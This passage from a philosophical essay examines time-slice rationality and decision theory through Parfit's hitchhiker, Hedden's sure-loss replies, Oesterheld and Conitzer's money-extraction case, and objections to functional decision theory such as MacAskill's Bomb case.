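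In another of his examples, lightning strikes a person halfway through an inference and wipes the evidence from her mind. A second lightning strike puts another person into the state of somebody halfway through the same inference, and she completes it. Together, what happens in the first person's mind before the strike and in the second person's mind after it matches an ordinary piece of reasoning moment by moment, but neither person has formed a belief in response to the evidence.

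A supporter of time-slice rationality could reply that good reasoning matters only because it leads to the right beliefs at each moment. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, reports that Hedden argues this because ideal beings could get everything right without reasoning at all. Lenman answers with Professor Lucky, who forms her beliefs and makes her decisions at random and happens to get every one of them right for her whole life. She counts as fully rational by Hedden's standard, but Lenman thinks she is not rational in any meaningful sense.

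Podgorski and Lenman make a good case that judging somebody's reasoning means looking at more than an instant. But this does little to support criticism of the traveller, whose reasoning in town lasts perhaps a minute and contains no mistake. She notices that she is safe, compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and keeps her money.

An instantaneous slice of a person may also be too brief to deliberate or act, since both take time. For this reason, *Prudence and Perdurance* assigns decisions to *agent-stages*, short stretches of a person's life that are long enough for her to deliberate. It defends the principle that each agent-stage has some reason to promote the well-being of later stages of the same person. The principle excludes earlier stages because, without backwards causation, nobody can affect them. Replacing instants with agent-stages does not change the traveller's problem,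 because she is still one stage in the desert and another in town. The principle also favours keeping the money, because it will benefit the woman who wakes up in town tomorrow and cannot help the one who was stranded.

Snedegar (2017) raises a different difficulty in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, arguing that rationality includes at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of a partial plan. Ann, for instance, might decide to study on Saturday without choosing a subject. If she never chooses one, she will waste the day, though there may be no particular moment at which she had to choose.

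The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action III* that a person can be rational at every moment of an afternoon and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. He imagines that he is baking a cake and stops to listen to the radio, because his mixer would drown it out. At each moment he would rather listen for a millisecond longer, and a millisecond makes no difference to the cake. But if he always acts on this preference, he will never finish baking.

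He draws the same lesson from the puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her electric shocks. She gets $100,000 each time she moves the device up one setting, and she can never move it back down. She can barely feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step seems worth taking. But at the highest settings, she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the pain. Tenenbaum argues that she may sometimes decline the option she prefers at that moment, and must do so at some point, although there is no exact point at which she has to stop.

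These examples seriously challenge Hedden's view, because it is hard to blame the spoiled cake on any single moment. But the baker still wants the cake he is failing to make, and the self-torturer still wants a life without much pain, whereas the traveller already has what her plan was meant to achieve. A norm about filling in plans would require her to look for a cash machine only if she still planned to pay the driver.

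### Why a change of mind looks irrational

People often seem to break norms of rationality that apply across time, which is puzzling if there are no such norms. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) compares contestants on two game shows. The first contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and another a skiing holiday. She can put a $50 voucher in either box before choosing which one to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. A moment later she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

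The second contestant prefers a holiday on a ranch to a cruise, but she does not know which box contains which holiday. The host has rolled a die, and there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch is in box A, and takes box A.

Both contestants end up without a voucher they could have had, and both chose sensibly at each step. It made sense for the first to put the voucher with the beach holiday as long as she thought she was at least 50% likely to still prefer the beach when she chose. Yet she looks foolish, while the second contestant only looks unlucky.

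Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her mistake. If she had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, everyone would have assumed she had wanted the beach all along. The second contestant could not hide hers, since the audience knew the odds and saw where she put the voucher. People depend on cooperation and look for partners who are predictable and make good bets. Doody suggests that they have therefore come to want a flattering but plausible story about themselves, even when nobody is watching. If the first contestant has this desire, going skiing may be a mistake by her own standards at the moment she does it, with no need for a norm that applies across time.

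Doody calls the evolutionary part of this explanation speculative, though he cites psychological research on how much people care about appearing consistent. If he is right, a real traveller may have a reason to pay, because she would like to be able to say that she kept her word. This reason belongs to the city self because it depends on what she wants now. A traveller who cares only about her money and her survival does not have it. Doody doubts that people's intuitions about such artificial agents are fully trustworthy, which is a further reason not to rely on the feeling that this traveller ought to pay.

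### Three arguments for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) with arguments from precommitment, from the value of information and from the utility that people achieve. According to the argument from precommitment, followers of causal and evidential decision theory have to spend time and money on binding themselves, whereas followers of FDT do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

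The argument from the value of information is mainly a problem for EDT, because its followers would pay large sums to avoid learning something true, which seems irrational. The follower of EDT would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold before she faces two transparent boxes. A follower of FDT expects $990,010 with her eyes open and $990,000 with them closed, so she would pay up to $10 to look. A follower of CDT expects $11,000 either way. Similarly, if the traveller follows EDT, it would be worth $979,010 to her in the desert to ensure that she will not know where she is when she decides whether to pay.

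According to the argument from utility, people who follow FDT end up better off. Imagine 1,000 travellers who would pay the driver and 1,000 who would refuse, and suppose that his forecasts are right 99% of the time:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number stranded in the desert | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who reach town | 990 | 10 |
| Average result for everyone stranded | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
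| Average result for those who reach town | −$1,000 | $0 |

Payers do far better on average among everyone who was stranded, but refusers do better among those who reach town. Both sides accept these figures. Anyone who uses the average for everyone stranded to determine whether it is rational to pay in town is judging the city self's choice from the desert self's standpoint. The argument is circular because the two sides disagree about whether that is the right standpoint.

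The argument from precommitment is circular in the same way. The desert self has good reason to bind the city self, but it doesn't follow, without a further assumption, that the city self should act as if she were bound. The argument from the value of information assumes that a person who hides a fact from her later self is in conflict with herself. If the two selves resemble two people, hiding the fact is less peculiar. A firm might avoid telling its negotiator the highest price it can afford, in case the other side reads it in his face, and neither the firm nor the negotiator would be irrational.

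But defending the refuser by pointing out that she is the richest person in town would be just as circular. That comparison leaves out the 990 refusers who died, which is fair only if the city self's standpoint is the right one. Schwarz's test has the same limitation, because it compares people who already face the same decision.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a Substack essay, argues that the case for FDT is circular. Followers of FDT do best by the measure FDT selects, but followers of CDT could say they do best by the causal measure, and followers of EDT by the evidential one. The essay also describes a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would take one, so two-boxers end up rich instead of one-boxers.

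This example is less damaging than the charge of circularity. A follower of FDT who expected to meet this predictor, but never to face Newcomb's problem itself, would adopt the policy of taking both boxes and would collect the money. The essay also claims that followers of EDT do best in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and so have better health on average. This seems mistaken. People who give up smoking because they follow EDT have the lesion as often as anyone else, and giving up does not protect them.

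### Losing money for certain

An argument that avoided both standpoints would have to show that somebody's choices are bad by her own standards at every time. Sure-loss arguments try to do this. Hedden discusses one that philosophers have used to defend conditionalization. In it, a woman thinks that *E* is 50% likely, and that if *E* is true, *H* is 75% likely. But if she learns that *E* is true, she will think *H* is only 65% likely.

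A bookmaker can exploit this. On the first day, he gives her one cent to accept two bets that she considers fair. If she then learns *E*, he gives her another cent to accept a third, which she also considers fair by then:

| What turns out to be true | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and *H* | $25 | $5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| *E* but not *H* | −$75 | $5 | $65 | −$5 |
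| Not *E* | $0 | −$5 | Not offered | −$5 |

She loses $5 whatever happens and gets back only a cent or two. Hedden replies that her two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma when *E* is true. Each prefers to accept her own bets whatever the other does, but both would rather that neither had accepted than that both had. Two prisoners can reach a bad outcome without either being irrational, so Hedden thinks two selves can too. He accepts that the selves, unlike the prisoners, usually care about each other, but they still lose because they disagree about which bets will pay off.

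Hedden also denies that a person can be irrational for carrying out a sequence of acts, because she can decide only what to do now and needs her later selves to cooperate in the rest. Lenman illustrates this with a variation on Parfit's young Russian, in which a nobleman gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative ones in old age. The gifts cancel out, so he could have kept his money to the same effect. Hedden thinks stable intentions, like a good memory, are an advantage but not something that rationality requires.

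His reply is consistent, but he hardly needs it to deal with the bookmaker case. He holds that the evidence supports only one degree of belief in *H*. If 75% was right on the supposition of *E*, it is still right once the woman learns *E*, so one of her selves has made a mistake. Two fully rational selves who forgot nothing would not take all three bets.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) present a harder case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

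Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box contains $3 must therefore add up to at least 1, so she gives at least one box a probability of 50% or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her and costs $1, so she buys it if she follows CDT. But a box she buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, so on average she loses $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25) and the seller gains it.

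In the second step of the case, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She is certain to lose $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by turning down both offers. A follower of EDT treats buying a box as evidence that it is empty, so she would not buy on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

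Defenders of CDT can borrow Hedden's reply. Monday's buyer treats Tuesday's buyer as another person who is about to waste money, and it is sensible to pay $0.20 to prevent an expected loss of $0.25. Tuesday's buyer would also have been following CDT. Two people in their positions could each choose well and still lose jointly, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Schwarz points out that followers of CDT cooperate with a twin they care about, which suggests that selves should do better than prisoners. But concern for Monday's self would not stop Tuesday's self from buying a box, because she expects the purchase to make them both richer.

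The reply also leaves out the loss Tuesday's buyer makes on her own. If Monday's offer never comes, there is only one decision and one self, and she still loses $0.25 on average. At least one box would always earn her $2, but she chooses such a box only a quarter of the time. As she leans towards one box, she becomes more confident that the money is in the other, like the man in Damascus who wants to flee whenever he expects to stay.

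Monday's buyer and Tuesday's buyer also seem to lack the kind of disagreement that would make them resemble two people. They want the same thing and have the same evidence about the boxes. If Monday's buyer could sign a contract to buy a particular box on Tuesday, she would calculate as Tuesday's buyer does and expect to gain at least $0.50. She therefore pays to prevent a purchase that she would make if the choice were hers. Hedden's bettor loses because her beliefs change in a way that her evidence does not support, but the beliefs of Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer need not change at all.

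This is strong evidence that something is wrong with CDT, but it does not favour judging the whole person. A follower of EDT who considers only her present act keeps her money on both days. If she were stranded in the desert and then driven to town, she would also keep the driver's $1,000.

### A bomb in the box

The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case, quoted in the 2026 essay, tests how much the whole-plan standard can demand of a later self. A person has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she forecast that the person would take the right one. Her forecasts were wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. The predictor left a note saying that she had forecast "right" and had therefore planted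 the bomb. The person has a happy life, but she is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

If dying is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, the two policies are worth

V(right) = −$100

V(left) = −*D*/10^24.

A policy of taking the left box is better unless death is worse than losing $10^26. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop, so the policy is hard to object to. A whole-plan agent and a follower of FDT therefore take the left box and burn, while followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live.

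The calculation is the same as for mechanical blackmail, with $100 in place of the blackmailer's demand and death in place of publication. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, going left is the better policy only if the predictor wrongly plants the bomb for fewer than one in 10,000 of the people who would go left. If she did so for 1% of them, going left would lose them the equivalent of $10,000 on average, and a whole-plan agent would go right too.

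But refusing blackmail is easier to admire than taking the left box in the Bomb case, because the blackmail victim stands up to a wrongdoer and her example may help other people. The Bomb case involves no wrongdoer and no one else who could be helped. Taking the left box seems less reasonable than refusing a blackmailer, though the arithmetic has the same form, just as burning money for the driverless car in the desert seemed less reasonable than paying a human driver.

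Defenders of FDT reply, as they do about blackmail, that a person who would go left will almost certainly never see the bomb. The note should astonish her. Even if she had thought there was only a one in a million chance that she would go right, a correct forecast of "right" would still be 10^18 times more likely than a mistake by the predictor, so she should expect to change her mind and go right. Anyone who imagines calmly going left to burn is imagining something close to impossible, and intuitions about such cases may be unreliable.

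The essay also gives an example in which the later self usually has to make the sacrifice. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only the people she forecasts will painfully cut off a leg 30 years later, for no benefit, and she is right 99.9% of the time. Almost everyone with a policy of cutting off a leg will therefore wake up and have to do it. If waking is worth *W* and losing the leg costs *L*, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is better if *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*.

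The desert case has the same structure. On the earlier figures, honesty would still be the better policy if the driver charged $989,000, almost as much as the traveller's life is worth to her. The whole-plan standard can therefore require a later self to give up nearly everything the plan gained for her. This is easy to overlook when the fare is $1,000, because most people think a rescued traveller should pay that much anyway.

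A follower of FDT may answer that the person looking at the bomb cannot tell whether she is real or a simulation. The essay replies that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so she knows she is real. It adds that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the real person. The stipulation answers the simulation argument, but FDT's advice does not depend on that argument, so its followers would still go left.

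### Useful dispositions and rational acts

The essay explains all these cases by arguing that a disposition can be useful even though the acts it leads to are irrational, as Parfit said of the man who ignores threats and dies rather than give up a coconut.

A defender of CDT can use this distinction to answer the claim that payers do better. They can accept that it is better to be a payer without accepting that paying in town is rational. According to the essay, a decision theory is about which choices are rational, and how to program an AI is a different question.

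A drawback of the distinction is that a perfectly rational person may be right to wish she were less rational. Parfit accepted this consequence, but Gauthier did not.

Defenders of FDT can also ask why "rational" should describe acts and not policies. Each side could keep its own usage, but the traveller in town would still have to decide whether to hand over $1,000. She can agree that paying was the better policy and still ask why that should settle the matter now that she is safe. Repeating what the policy was worth in the desert gives her no new reason to pay. The fact that paying will make her poorer is at least something she still cares about, though treating it as decisive also assumes that her present standpoint is the one that counts.

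The distinction also matters to the essay's other objection, that FDT has no definite content. A predictor rarely runs exactly the same algorithm as the person she is predicting. Applying FDT then depends on what the predictor's algorithm would have produced if the person's had produced something else, and according to the essay, there is no fact about that.

The person could use correlations to find an answer, by asking how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm outputs "one box". The essay objects that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose the predictor looks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning that her algorithm outputs "one box" would make the person more confident that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box, even though FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations.

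Restricting the correlations to other algorithms does not help. In a modified smoking lesion problem, an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion. If she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision correlates with the output of another algorithm, so she would give up smoking for the same bad reason as a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT).

It may not be clear when two systems run the same algorithm. The essay borrows MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill concludes that nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right.

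A reader who accepts decision theories of this kind replied below the essay. He agreed that the Bomb case is tough, and he disliked the idea that a follower of FDT changes the past. But he objected to calling FDT "devoid of genuine content", because he thought a critic could reject the theory and still recognise its important ideas. He also pointed to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. On that account, he said, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

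Chalmers's account may help with the calculators, but it does not determine what a merely similar algorithm would have done. This matters for the hitchhiker because a driver who watches for a blush is not running anything like the traveller's decision procedure. In town, a traveller who follows FDT has to decide whether the driver's forecast would have been different if her procedure had produced a different output. Her desert self does not face this difficulty when she decides whether to make herself trustworthy, because she only needs to know how the driver treats people who would pay, which she could learn by watching him.
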